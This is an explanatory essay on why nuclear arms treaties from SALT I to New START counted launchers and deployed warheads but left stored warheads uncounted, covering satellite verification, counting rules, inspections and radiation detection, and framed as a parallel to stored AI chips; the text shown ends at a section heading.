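# Why arms treaties left stored nuclear warheads uncounted, and whether stored AI chips pose the same problem

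## Warheads, launchers and what the treaties counted

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed a series of nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union, and later Russia. They limited missiles, silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, and eventually the warheads mounted on missiles. None of them limited the warheads stored in bunkers and depots, which now make up most of the warheads the two countries own. People who want an international limit on the computing power behind artificial intelligence face what looks like much the same problem, because a finished AI chip can also sit switched off in a warehouse.

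A warhead is the nuclear explosive device, a delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to a target, and a launcher is the silo, submarine tube or mobile vehicle that fires a missile. The three do not come in fixed proportions. The US Navy has 14 Ohio-class submarines with 20 working tubes each, or 280 launchers. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox, 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says the missiles for those tubes could carry 2,240 warheads, eight apiece, but that only about 970 are aboard. A correct count of the tubes therefore shows the most warheads the fleet could carry, but not how many it does carry or how many are ashore.

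A deployed warhead is one that is mounted on a missile ready for use, or that a treaty's rules count as deployed. A stored warhead, also called "nondeployed" by treaties and officials, is kept in a bunker or depot. Strategic warheads are for the long-range missiles and heavy bombers that the two countries use to threaten each other's territory. Nonstrategic warheads, often called tactical, are for shorter-range weapons.

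### The life of a warhead

Workers assemble warheads for American submarines at the Pantex Plant in Texas, the only site where the United States assembles nuclear weapons and takes them apart. Special vehicles carry each warhead to a depot and eventually to bunkers at the submarine's home port. The Pacific fleet's bunkers are at the Strategic Weapons Facility Pacific, beside the submarine base at Kitsap in Washington state. The warhead is stored until a crew mounts it on a missile with a few others and the missile is loaded into a launch tube. It is then deployed, though the device itself is unchanged.

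A warhead does not stay on its missile permanently. Tritium, the radioactive gas that boosts the yield of modern designs, decays by half about every twelve years, so technicians must replace it. They also remove warheads to check how they are ageing. A warhead that needs work goes back to a bunker on the base, or to Pantex if the work is more extensive, and another replaces it on the missile. The same warhead can move between "deployed" and "stored" several times in its life.

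When the military retires a warhead, the Department of Energy takes custody of it, and it may then wait years to be dismantled. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey by a team at the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the country keeps nuclear weapons at 24 locations at home and in Europe. By far the largest collection is in an underground complex at Kirtland, south of Albuquerque, and most of the weapons there are retired and waiting to be dismantled at Pantex. Pantex dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year on average in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, the present backlog would take about nineteen years to clear.

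Dismantling a warhead does not necessarily destroy its parts. Pantex still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated for 2026). Newer bombs also reuse parts of older ones. The B61-12, for example, contains a modified version of the B61-4's nuclear package.

Much less is public about the Russian system. Russia has declared that all its nonstrategic warheads are in central storage, and the same team thinks Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 retired warheads a year.

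### Why states keep warheads in storage

Some warheads are in storage for routine reasons. A navy needs spares to keep its missiles loaded while other warheads are under repair, and retired warheads have to be stored until they are dismantled. Bombers add several hundred more, since in peacetime neither country normally flies them with nuclear weapons aboard. Their bombs and cruise missiles are kept in bunkers at the air base or further away. Knox puts the number of American weapons assigned to bombers at about 780, with about 300 of them at bomber bases and the rest at Kirtland.

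The reserve for reloading missiles matters more for arms control. After the Cold War both countries left many missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, and kept other warheads that could be added to them. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy, described the American reserve as "a technical hedge against any future problems" with warheads or delivery systems, and as insurance against worsening international security. If one type of warhead develops a fault, another type can replace it.

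That hedge is also the means of a rapid expansion. Knox works through the American case:

- Trucks could bring another 480 weapons to the bomber bases within weeks.
- The submarines could take on some 950 more warheads in about six months, as boats came in from patrol.
- The land-based missiles, some of which can hold three warheads instead of one, could take 400 more, but the work would need several years.

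The total would be about 3,500 weapons on missiles and at bomber bases, roughly double the present number, even if no new warheads were built. Arms control specialists call a rapid rise above a treaty limit *breakout*. By Knox's figures, Russia could do the same on a smaller scale, though some analysts she cites think its potential is thousands of warheads larger. The estimates differ because people outside Russia know so little about its stored warheads.

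### Six agreements

The two governments reached six main agreements on these weapons. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), a catalogue for members of Congress, sets out the limits of the 1970s. *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Glaser, 2024), a set of Princeton lecture slides, tallies the inspections under the later treaties. In the treaties, "national technical means" refers to a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors.

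| Agreement (year signed) | What it counted | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers: a freeze on land-based ones (1,054 American, 1,618 Soviet) and caps on submarine tubes (710 and 950) | National technical means; no inspectors on the ground |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | Launchers and heavy bombers: 2,400 a side, falling to 2,250, with lower limits for those with multiple-warhead missiles | National technical means; no inspectors on the ground |
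| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and their launchers: all to be eliminated | About 850 on-site inspections; permanent monitors outside a missile plant in each country |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers a side, and 6,000 warheads attributed to them by type | National technical means, data exchanges and more than 1,100 on-site inspections |
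| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Strategic warheads: 1,700 to 2,200 a side, with no agreed definition of which ones counted | Nothing of its own; START I inspections continued until 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | National technical means, data exchanges, serial numbers on missiles and bombers, and 328 on-site inspections |

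The middle column shows that each treaty counted something closer to the warhead itself. SALT I counted missile silos and submarine launch tubes. START I counted warheads, but its counting rules assigned a fixed number to each type of missile, regardless of how many it actually carried. For missiles, New START replaced that fixed number with the number of warheads actually mounted, but it did not count warheads in storage.

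The INF Treaty eliminated almost 2,700 missiles under inspection, but it let their owners remove and keep the nuclear devices first. New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers included those out of service, so that neither side could hold a large stock of spare launchers, but it did not cover spare warheads. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry or how many were stored at its base.

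The Moscow Treaty comes closest to an exception. When the Bush administration sent it to the Senate, it explained that the United States had chosen to include weapons stored at bomber bases in its own count. The treaty did not require Russia to count the same way, and it gave neither side a way to check the other's figure. The United States later sought a limit on all Russian warheads, including nonstrategic ones, but no such treaty followed.

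New START expired in February 2026. Ten months later, no negotiations on a successor were under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

### How large the uncounted part is

The newest independent estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists. Its American survey gives estimates for February 2026, and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for March.

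| Estimated warheads, early 2026 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| On land-based and submarine missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 |
| At bomber bases (and, for the US, air bases in Europe) | 400 | 200 |
| Stored elsewhere for possible use | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 |

The team classes the weapons at air bases as deployed because crews could load them quickly. Even counting them this way, about two-thirds of the two countries' warheads are in reserve or retired. The weapons at air bases are also stored in bunkers, so more than 70 percent of the warheads are not on a missile. Of Russia's 2,604 reserve warheads, 810 are strategic and 1,794 are nonstrategic, and no treaty has ever limited the nonstrategic warheads themselves.

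Official American figures show the same gap with less guesswork. In May 2023 the United States declared that it had 1,419 warheads under New START's counting rules as of March 1 that year. It later disclosed that its military stockpile held 3,748 warheads that September, excluding all retired ones. The treaty count therefore included fewer than two in five of the warheads available to the American military.

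The Russian column is much less reliable than the American one. When the US government released its 2023 stockpile figure, the federation's estimate turned out to be only 40 warheads too low. Russia has published no figure that would allow a similar check. In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, put the Russian arsenal at about 4,600 warheads, up to 2,000 of them nonstrategic. It was the first time in more than three decades that the US government had published such a total, and Kristensen and colleagues raised their own nonstrategic estimate in response. Their estimate is therefore not fully independent of the American one, and they say they have no great confidence in it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, does not provide a second opinion, because two members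 of the same team wrote it.

Decades of arms control gave each side a precise picture of the other's loaded missiles but left the number of warheads in storage uncertain by a factor of two. In September 2022, in the last data it supplied under New START, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. American inspectors had spent years spot-checking such figures at Russian bases. For several years, the US government has estimated that Russia also has 1,000 to 2,000 nonstrategic warheads, nearly all of them in storage. Fifteen years ago, the estimate was 2,000 to 4,000.

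In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies considered what a treaty covering stored weapons would require. In the passage that Glaser reproduces, the committee expected such a treaty to need new methods, and at least some access to storage areas, in person or remotely, and a way to confirm how many warheads were there. Meeting those requirements involves three separate problems. The first is detecting a stored warhead from outside, since a satellite that can find every bunker may still not show what is inside. The second is enabling an inspector to recognise a warhead without learning how it works. The third is knowing whether the owner has declared every warhead, because an inspector who can identify every warhead she is shown learns nothing about one in another building.

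## What satellites could count, and how launchers became the unit

A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft with a heavy door on top, a fence around it and a road leading to it. Builders dig it in the open over many months, and afterwards it cannot move. The Soviet Union also built its silos in groups, which made them easier to recognise from above. On 20 June 1969, *The President's Daily Brief* (1969), the intelligence summary for the American president, listed three new groups of launchers in the latest satellite photographs. The Soviet Union had by then started five groups that year, after five in 1967 and six in 1968. In total, 43 groups were finished or under construction. American analysts therefore knew roughly how many silos the Soviet Union would have well before the silos held missiles.

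Submarines move, but analysts could keep count of them by constantly watching the yards where they were built, as Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman pointed out in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University. By their account, the best American satellites could, in clear air, make out details between six inches and a foot across from 100 miles up. A launch tube's hatch is several times that size.

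Milburn and Watman also tried to estimate the chance of hiding a new weapon. A new missile goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could watch for every stage except research. If it had only an even chance of noticing each of the other four, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. This assumes that the four chances are independent, but a state that hides one stage well will probably hide the next one well too, which would make the chance of missing all four higher. The estimate also applies only to new weapons, because a warhead that already exists can be moved into a bunker without further development, testing or production.

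### Giving up on inspectors

Between 1946 and 1970 American negotiators insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and Soviet negotiators usually answered that inspection was an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a RAND Corporation analyst's paper that the US government released in 2025, traces how the American position gave way. By 1965 some American arms control officials thought they could check a limit on missile launchers without entering the Soviet Union. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, publicly suggested that the United States rely on its own capabilities. From July 1968 the government was privately ready to do so, but it kept asking for inspections until the Soviet side flatly refused in 1970.

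The phrase "national technical means" came out of the same argument, beginning with the test ban talks of the early 1960s. Perry credits the Soviet side with the word "technical". Neither government officially explained what the phrase covered, which let both sides accept spy satellites without having to discuss them.

In July 1969, as it prepared for arms talks with the Soviet Union, the Nixon administration created the Verification Panel, a committee of the National Security Council, to judge whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance with each limit under consideration. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII* covers the panel's first meetings. The White House's declassified *Verification Panel Meeting* (1969) records a session on 31 October, less than three weeks before the talks opened in Helsinki. Elliot Richardson, the number two at the State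 Department, wanted the panel's report to spell out which options were sensitive to cheating and how much the cheating would matter. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of Henry Kissinger's staff, went further and said that an option sensitive to cheating was unacceptable even if it was fine on strategic grounds.

That was one official's remark in a three-page note, and the note does not show the panel adopting it as a rule. But the agreement the two governments signed in 1972 closely fits the remark.

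### SALT I

The SALT I Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new fixed silos after 1 July 1972. In practice this froze the United States at 1,054 and the Soviet Union at 1,618. The Soviet number was an American estimate of silos in service and under construction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* put the silos in service at 1,527 that October, so most of the others were presumably still under construction.

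The United States had 656 submarine launch tubes and could go up to 710, on no more than 44 submarines. The Soviet Union could go from 740 tubes to 950, on no more than 62. For each extra tube, a country had to dismantle an older launcher. Both sides could modernise their silos but could not enlarge them by more than 10 to 15 percent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. A larger silo could hold a larger missile, and satellites could measure a silo's size.

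Article V of the agreement dealt with checking, in three short provisions:

- Each side would use its own national technical means to check the other.
- Neither side would interfere with the other's means.
- Neither side would use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them.

Blinding a satellite or hiding a silo from it would therefore have been a violation, even if every silo count was correct. But the concealment ban did not require either side to change its existing construction, assembly or overhaul practices, and Perry reports that Americans later thought the Soviet Union had taken unfair advantage of this. SALT II kept the exemption but banned shelters over silos if they interfered with verification.

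Satellites could even follow the dismantling of a launcher. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, describes the usual method for a silo, in which crews pulled out the cables, blew up the shaft and filled it with dirt. For a submarine, they could cut out the section with the tubes and weld the rest of the hull back together. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*, from the mid-1970s, records 59 old Soviet launchers on which this work was complete or nearly complete, and activity at sites with 49 more.

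### Why missiles and warheads stayed out

Lowenthal attributes the choice of launchers "in part" to the limits of monitoring. An analyst with satellite photographs can see raw materials arriving at a missile factory and workers changing shifts, but she cannot tell what the factory makes unless the product comes out in view of a camera or somebody is inside to see it. A finished missile fits in any large shed and a warhead fits in a much smaller one, so a limit on either would have required trusting the other side's count.

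Limiting launchers also had military value, because a missile with no silo or tube is hard to fire. A cap on launchers therefore limits how many missiles a country can fire at once, however many spares it owns. The argument is weaker if crews can reload. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-17 and SS-18, were ejected from their silos before their engines lit, which left the silos fit for reuse, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly crews could load a second missile.

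The SALT II treaty (1979) tried to limit reloading without counting spare missiles. It banned rapid-reload systems and banned storing missiles at launch sites beyond the normal one per launcher. A country could still keep spares elsewhere. The treaty's limits did cover arms "in reserve, in storage, or mothballed", but these were mainly launchers and bombers, such as bombers parked in the desert.

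Satellites cannot reliably count truck-mounted missile launchers, because the launchers have no fixed site. The United States therefore wanted to ban mobile missiles, but the Soviet Union refused, and SALT I left them out.

Verification was only one reason warheads went uncounted. The United States was also ahead in warheads in 1972 and did not want to freeze them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that May, defends the deal by arguing that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so a freeze would stop a Soviet build-up without requiring it to give up any planned launchers.

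### Several warheads on one missile

The American lead came from missiles that carry several warheads and release each toward a different target. These warheads are called *MIRVs*, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, and in treaty counting the two terms mean much the same thing. Minuteman III, an American land-based missile, carried three warheads. The United States put 550 of these missiles into silos that had held single-warhead missiles, which added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. SALT I did not prohibit this, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes, and both countries did it.

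From then on, a count of silos gave no reliable idea of the number of warheads. Satellites could not help. According to Perry, national technical means had a "nonexistent" ability to tell a multiple-warhead missile from a similar single-warhead one, or to detect when crews swapped one kind of load for the other.

American officials looked for an outward sign they could count instead. According to *SALT Verification Panel Meeting*, Weiss's (1973) summary for the State Department, the CIA argued at a September 1973 meeting that the new Soviet multiple-warhead missiles would need altered silos, and that the largest would need a new kind of silo. If so, analysts could count the altered silos. The Defense Intelligence Agency was less sure that the alterations would be necessary.

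The negotiators of SALT II turned to flight tests. A state can hide the warheads on a missile in a silo much more easily than those released in flight, which radars and ships track to the point of impact. Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, told the Senate that a new weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could observe enough of them. SALT II therefore used counting rules, which tie a number or a category to a visible object. Under the rule Americans called "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", if a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile.

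The rule also applied to launchers, sometimes despite what was known about the missiles inside them. All the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile fields, counted as multiple-warhead launchers, even though the CIA had reported 120 launchers there in 1972 for the older SS-11, which was not on the treaty's list of multiple-warhead missiles. Newer missiles had gone into silos alongside them, and the two kinds of silo looked too similar from above. SALT II required any silo later converted for a multiple-warhead missile to look different from the outside. The Soviet Union also had to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that satellites could distinguish them from bombers.

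SALT II still set no overall limit on warheads. It allowed 1,200 multiple-warhead missile launchers, of which no more than 820 could be on land, and it barred each side from loading a missile with more warheads than it had tested on that type. No land-based missile could carry more than ten, so the treaty implied a ceiling of 8,200 warheads on land-based multiple-warhead missiles, which was too high to be much of a restraint. In 1991, START I multiplied the number of warheads assigned to each missile type by the number of missiles of that type and capped the resulting total.

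### When the assigned number is wrong

The number of warheads assigned to a missile can be far from the number it carries. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads, for example, but deployed it with three. When the Reagan administration proposed in 1982 to limit each side to 5,000 missile warheads, with no more than 2,500 on land-based missiles, Lowenthal calculated what would happen if each missile were counted as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with.

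| 550 Minuteman III missiles | Warheads per missile | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 3 | 1,650 |
| At the tested maximum | 7 | 3,850 |

The rule would have counted 2,200 warheads that were not on U.S. missiles, and the Minuteman III alone would have exceeded the limit of 2,500 land-based warheads. To stay under it, the Air Force could have kept only 357 Minuteman IIIs, which would actually have carried 1,071 warheads. Lowenthal also saw a perverse incentive to load every missile fully, since it would count as full anyway.

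SALT II listed Minuteman III at seven warheads, but the United States stated that it had no plans to deploy more than three and would not do so. Lowenthal doubted that either side could accept such a statement once the arsenals were smaller and cheating offered a greater advantage. START I credited Minuteman III with three, its actual load, and let inspectors open selected missiles to check that they carried no more than their assigned number. The numbers in START I therefore reflected bargaining as well as what each missile could lift.

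### Opening one missile

By 2010 the United States and Russia had taken warheads off many of their missiles, so assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile would have overstated how many were deployed. At eight warheads per missile, the Ohio-class submarines alone would have exceeded New START's limit of 1,550, though they carry far fewer. New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile. Satellites couldn't see that number, so inspectors had to check it in person.

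1. **The declaration.** Every six months the two governments exchanged data on their forces. When a team arrived at a base, the host's officers also told it how many warheads each deployed missile there was carrying.
2. **The choice.** The inspectors gave short notice of their arrival in the country and named the base only after landing, and the host then had to stop moving missiles out of it. After hearing the declared numbers, the inspectors picked one missile.
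3. **The covers.** The host's crew exposed the front section of the missile, either in place or at a nearby building. Before the inspectors saw it, the crew put a separate cover over each warhead, to hide its exact shape.
4. **The count.** The inspectors looked at the front section, counted the covered objects and compared the result with the number declared for that missile.
5. **The radiation check.** A front section may also hold objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, the inspectors could ask to test it with a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons. They measured the background level first and then the object. A reading close to background meant that the host's description stood.

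In 1977, Perry doubted that Americans would ever accept Soviet inspectors going from silo to silo, lifting nose cones and looking at the fittings inside. Under New START, covers over the warheads allowed Russian inspectors to count them without seeing the fittings.

Inspectors used the radiation check only on objects that the host said were not warheads. They did not test the covered objects that the host had declared to be warheads. A ceiling did not require that test, because a country that passes off a dummy as a warhead only uses up its own allowance, while one that disguises a warhead as something else could exceed the limit. If a treaty required states to hand over warheads for dismantling, inspectors would need to test the declared warheads too, because a state could cheat by handing over dummies.

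### One bomber, one warhead

This method did not work for bombers. An inspector who counted the weapons aboard a bomber in peacetime would have found none, because both countries keep them in storage. Counting what a bomber could carry would have given too high a number, since SALT II had allowed up to twenty long-range cruise missiles on a single B-52. Counting the stored weapons would have meant letting inspectors into the bunkers or trusting a declaration that nobody could check.

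The negotiators settled on one warhead per bomber. START I had already used that number for bombers without long-range cruise missiles, partly because a bomber takes hours to arrive and is poorly suited to a surprise attack. The rule made each bomber use up a little of the warhead limit without estimating how many warheads it carried, and a satellite or an inspector on the runway could check the count by counting aircraft.

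The United States planned to keep no more than 60 deployed nuclear bombers under New START, so the treaty would count its bomber force as at most 60 warheads, although Knox estimated that about 780 weapons were assigned to it.

### Did the treaties count the wrong thing?

Critics have attacked these rules from two sides. People who wanted smaller arsenals complained, correctly, that SALT I froze the number of missile silos while the number of warheads rose. Others thought New START was too lenient toward Russia. Smith (2020) makes that case in detail in *Verification After the New START Treaty*. He had drafted a classified critique of the treaty in 2010 as a staff member of the Senate intelligence committee.

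Smith prefers START I's method, which assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, because the United States could check the count from orbit. Analysts counted the missiles of each type, except for mobile ones, and multiplied by the assigned number. Under New START, checking how many warheads missiles actually carried depended on ten inspections a year, which reached 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. Smith argues that such a sample could not logically prove that the whole force was under the limit of 1,550 warheads.

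That is true of every sample, but a cheat would still risk being caught. Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random each year. The chance that all ten picks would miss the overloaded missiles is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance of catching at least one is about 65 percent in the first year and 96 percent after three. The real odds would have been somewhat lower, because some inspections took place at bomber bases. Still, each inspection compared the warheads on one missile with the number declared for that missile, so a single mismatch would have been evidence of a false declaration. Smith himself recommends that the United States treat any mismatch as a violation.

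His argument about breakout is stronger. Under New START, a country could test a missile with ten warheads, deploy it with one, count one and keep the other nine in a bunker. Under a strict assigned number, the missile counts as ten wherever the other nine are. This is an underrated advantage of the older rule. It never counted stored warheads, but it left few missiles with room for them, because each missile counted against the limit as if it were fully loaded.

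But strict numbers would have forced the Navy to give up submarines or launch tubes to stay under New START's limit. The alternative was to negotiate lower numbers, as START I did for Minuteman III, but that would have brought back the room for extra warheads. Smith attributes the choice to minor cost savings, administrative convenience and "warhead deployment flexibility". The flexibility presumably mattered a good deal to a military that wanted to keep its submarines and spread fewer warheads among them.

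His other complaint is about mobile missiles, which are hard to count by satellite. Under START I, American monitors outside the Russian plant that made them, at Votkinsk, counted the missiles as they came out. New START dropped both the monitors and the limit on spare mobile missiles. According to Smith, monitoring at Votkinsk and at its American counterpart in Utah had cost the United States only about $12 million a year.

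The defence of all these rules is that a rough count both sides can check is more useful than an exact count neither can verify. The Moscow Treaty comes closest to testing this, since it limited warheads directly but left each government to trust the other's figure. In 1979, Milburn and Watman had argued for a modest standard, under which verification is adequate if timely discovery is likely enough to deter a significant violation, even if small ones go undetected. Launcher counts met that standard well for a secret force of new silos or submarines.

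They met it less well for warheads already in storage. The Senate was worried enough about this in 2010 to require the president to certify each year that national technical means could give timely warning of a Russian breakout. The Obama and Trump administrations both certified this, which Smith thinks would surprise anyone who had read the classified estimate. He concedes that Russia appears to have kept to the treaty. He thinks Russia had little reason to cheat, since it could legally prepare to add warheads from storage.

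For strategic missiles, a launcher count at least limits where stored warheads could go. It does not help with Russia's roughly 1,800 nonstrategic warheads. Many of the weapons that carry them can also carry ordinary explosives, so counting launchers would not show how many nuclear warheads there were.

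## What a storage bunker hides

Anyone counting those nonstrategic warheads has to do it where Russia keeps them, which means finding the depots and then learning how many warheads each one holds. Satellites are good for finding depots, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside. Radiation detectors cannot either, unless the owner lets someone carry one in.

### A depot in Belarus

In February 2023 the CIA reported that a senior Russian defence official had inspected a site near Asipovichy, in central Belarus, as a possible warhead store. Russia had recently supplied Belarus with launchers for the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The CIA report leaked, and outside analysts began studying satellite images of an ammunition depot east of the town.

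By the middle of that year a double fence was going up. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Nuclear Weapons Deployment Plans in Belarus*, analysts compared the site with known Russian warhead depots and called themselves "underwhelmed". They had expected to see several things that were missing:

- **More fences.** Russian warhead depots normally have three or four. With fewer, people moving about inside can set off the microwave sensors by accident.
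- **A bunker.** None was visible inside the new fence, and warheads need a controlled climate as well as protection.
- **Quarters for the guards.** The 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Russian defence ministry that looks after warheads, would need separate housing. Bill Moon, who worked alongside it for decades, puts the likely contingent at about 100 people in the Federation of American Scientists' *Video Indicates that Lida Air Base Might Get Russian "Nuclear Sharing" Mission*.
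- **Distance from ordinary explosives.** The depot was next to a store of conventional munitions, which would be very unusual for nuclear warheads.
- **A secure railway stop.** Belarusian railway monitors had named a station where the warheads would arrive, but analysts found no new construction there.

Some of these signs appeared later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* includes an image from January 2024 that shows four lines of fence, a roofed guard post and a strip about 20 metres wide cleared of trees. By May 2025 there was also a covered unloading ramp, probably leading to a bunker, and a new platform that analysts took to be part of a rail link, according to LRT's *Satellite images show major Russian nuclear build-up, including near Lithuania* (2025).

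Vladimir Putin had announced in June 2023 that the first warheads were already in Belarus. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, thought in 2025 that they were probably still near Bryansk, in Russia, about 300 kilometres away. After two years of satellite images, experts could describe the fences in detail but could only make an informed guess about whether there were any warheads behind them.

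The contents of Russian depots with a longer history are no easier to identify. Kristensen's *Russia Upgrades Nuclear Weapons Storage Site In Kaliningrad* tracks crews digging up one of three buried bunkers in 2016 and covering it again in 2018. He could not tell whether the site held warheads or would receive them only in a crisis. At a depot near Tver, northwest of Moscow, workers built a new fence and guard post, and then what looked like weapons trucks arrived. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Upgrades Western Nuclear Weapons Storage Sites* says it is "impossible to determine" from the images whether weapons were there.

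A tactical warhead weighs 200 to 300 kilograms, and LRT describes it as about the size of a small oven. A bunker with room for dozens looks the same from above when it holds only two. Like a launch tube, a bunker can hold only so many warheads, but Russia has several dozen storage sites, so adding up their capacities would give a ceiling far too high to be useful.

### What a warhead gives off

Warheads are radioactive, so inspectors could look for them with a radiation detector instead of a camera. Every warhead contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both, and the two materials differ greatly in how easily they can be detected.

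Plutonium gives off neutrons, which pass through most materials fairly easily. Nearly all of them come from plutonium-240, an impurity that makes up about 6 percent of weapon plutonium. Its nuclei sometimes split on their own. Plutonium also gives off gamma rays, which are high-energy light.

Highly enriched uranium gives off hardly any neutrons, and most of its gamma rays are weak. At 150 kiloelectronvolts, close to the energy of uranium-235's strongest gamma ray, 0.1 millimetres of uranium or 0.3 millimetres of lead absorbs half the rays, according to *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014). A lump of uranium therefore absorbs most of its own radiation, and a 3-millimetre lead sheet would let through only about one ray in a thousand.

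The standard estimates of how this affects detection come from *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), by a joint American and Soviet team. The team calculated the radiation from four simplified warheads, each with a core of plutonium or enriched uranium inside a *tamper*, a heavy layer that briefly holds the core together as it explodes. The tamper was either tungsten or depleted uranium, which is mostly uranium-238 and emits a more penetrating gamma ray.

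| Core | Tamper | Neutrons per second | Strongest gamma ray, per second | Greatest detection distance in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg plutonium | Depleted uranium | 400,000 | 60,000 | 40 m |
| 4 kg plutonium | Tungsten | 400,000 | 600 | 40 m |
| 12 kg enriched uranium | Depleted uranium | 1,400 | 100,000 | 15 m |
| 12 kg enriched uranium | Tungsten | 30 | 30 | 0.3 m |

The distances are for an unshielded warhead and a detector weighing about 100 kilograms. They also assume that the operator knows the natural background radiation and that it stays constant, so Fetter and colleagues call them theoretical maxima. The team designed the uranium and tungsten model as a worst case. They doubted that either country had a warhead so hard to detect, but thought one could be built.

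### From one metre to orbit

Neutrons thin out with distance because they spread over a larger and larger sphere, and any material in the way removes some of them. The number that reaches a detector is roughly

F = S × e^(−x/λ) ÷ (4πr²)

where F is the number of neutrons crossing each square metre per second, S is the number the warhead emits per second, and r is the distance in metres. The shield is x thick, and λ is the thickness that cuts the neutrons to about 37 percent.

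For the plutonium models, S is 400,000. Fetter and colleagues' shielding examples use lithium hydride and tungsten. For ordinary concrete, a common round figure for λ is 11 centimetres, so every 25 centimetres cuts fast neutrons about tenfold and a metre cuts them about ten-thousandfold. Cosmic rays produce a natural background of about 50 neutrons per square metre per second at sea level.

| Position of the detector | Warhead neutrons per square metre per second | Comparison |
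|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 32,000 | 640 times the background |
| 50 metres away | 13 | A quarter of the background |
| 50 metres away, behind a metre of concrete | 0.0013 | One 40,000th of the background |
| In orbit at 500 km, ignoring the air | 0.00000013 | One neutron every three months |

An operator may still be able to detect a signal weaker than the background by measuring for longer. The signal grows in proportion to the measuring time, while random fluctuations in the background grow only with the square root of that time. By the team's formula, their larger detector would need about three minutes to find the unshielded warhead at 50 metres. But the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal's strength. A metre of concrete makes the signal 10,000 times weaker, so detection would take 100 million times longer, or nearly 600 years. Some neutrons would bounce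 around in the concrete and come out slower, which the formula handles badly, but no plausible correction would bring the time down to the length of an inspection.

Earth piled over the bunker would make warheads even harder to detect, and the owner can add more shielding inside. Fetter and colleagues calculate that 20 centimetres of lithium hydride, weighing at least 300 kilograms, would hide the neutrons of a plutonium warhead from a hand-held detector one metre away for a minute. Hiding the gamma rays from a depleted-uranium tamper equally well would take 600 to 1,200 kilograms of tungsten. That much extra weight would be too heavy for most missiles but not for a storage room.

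Customs officers have a similar problem with shielded cargo. In 2002, ABC News journalists sent 15 pounds of depleted uranium through the Port of New York in a shipping container. Officers flagged the container as high-risk and screened it, but their equipment missed the uranium, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026).

An inspector can also fire neutrons at an object, which makes nuclei in any fissile core split and give off more neutrons. This is the best way to find a uranium warhead with a tungsten tamper. But the team estimated that portable equipment could detect an unshielded warhead from no more than about 16 metres away.

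Neutrons from a warhead in a bunker cannot be detected from orbit, because the air above the bunker weighs as much as about ten metres of water and would stop practically all of them. Even a weapon that was itself in orbit would be hard to confirm. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) proposes using a small inspecting satellite to detect the neutrons that protons trapped in the Earth's radiation belts would knock out of the weapon's uranium casing. The casing would release about ten times as many neutrons per second on average as the plutonium models emit, but at a distance of four kilometres the satellite would still need about a week to register an expected five. The method would not work for a bunker on the ground, because the belts lie far above the atmosphere and their protons do not reach it.

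### The cruiser *Slava*

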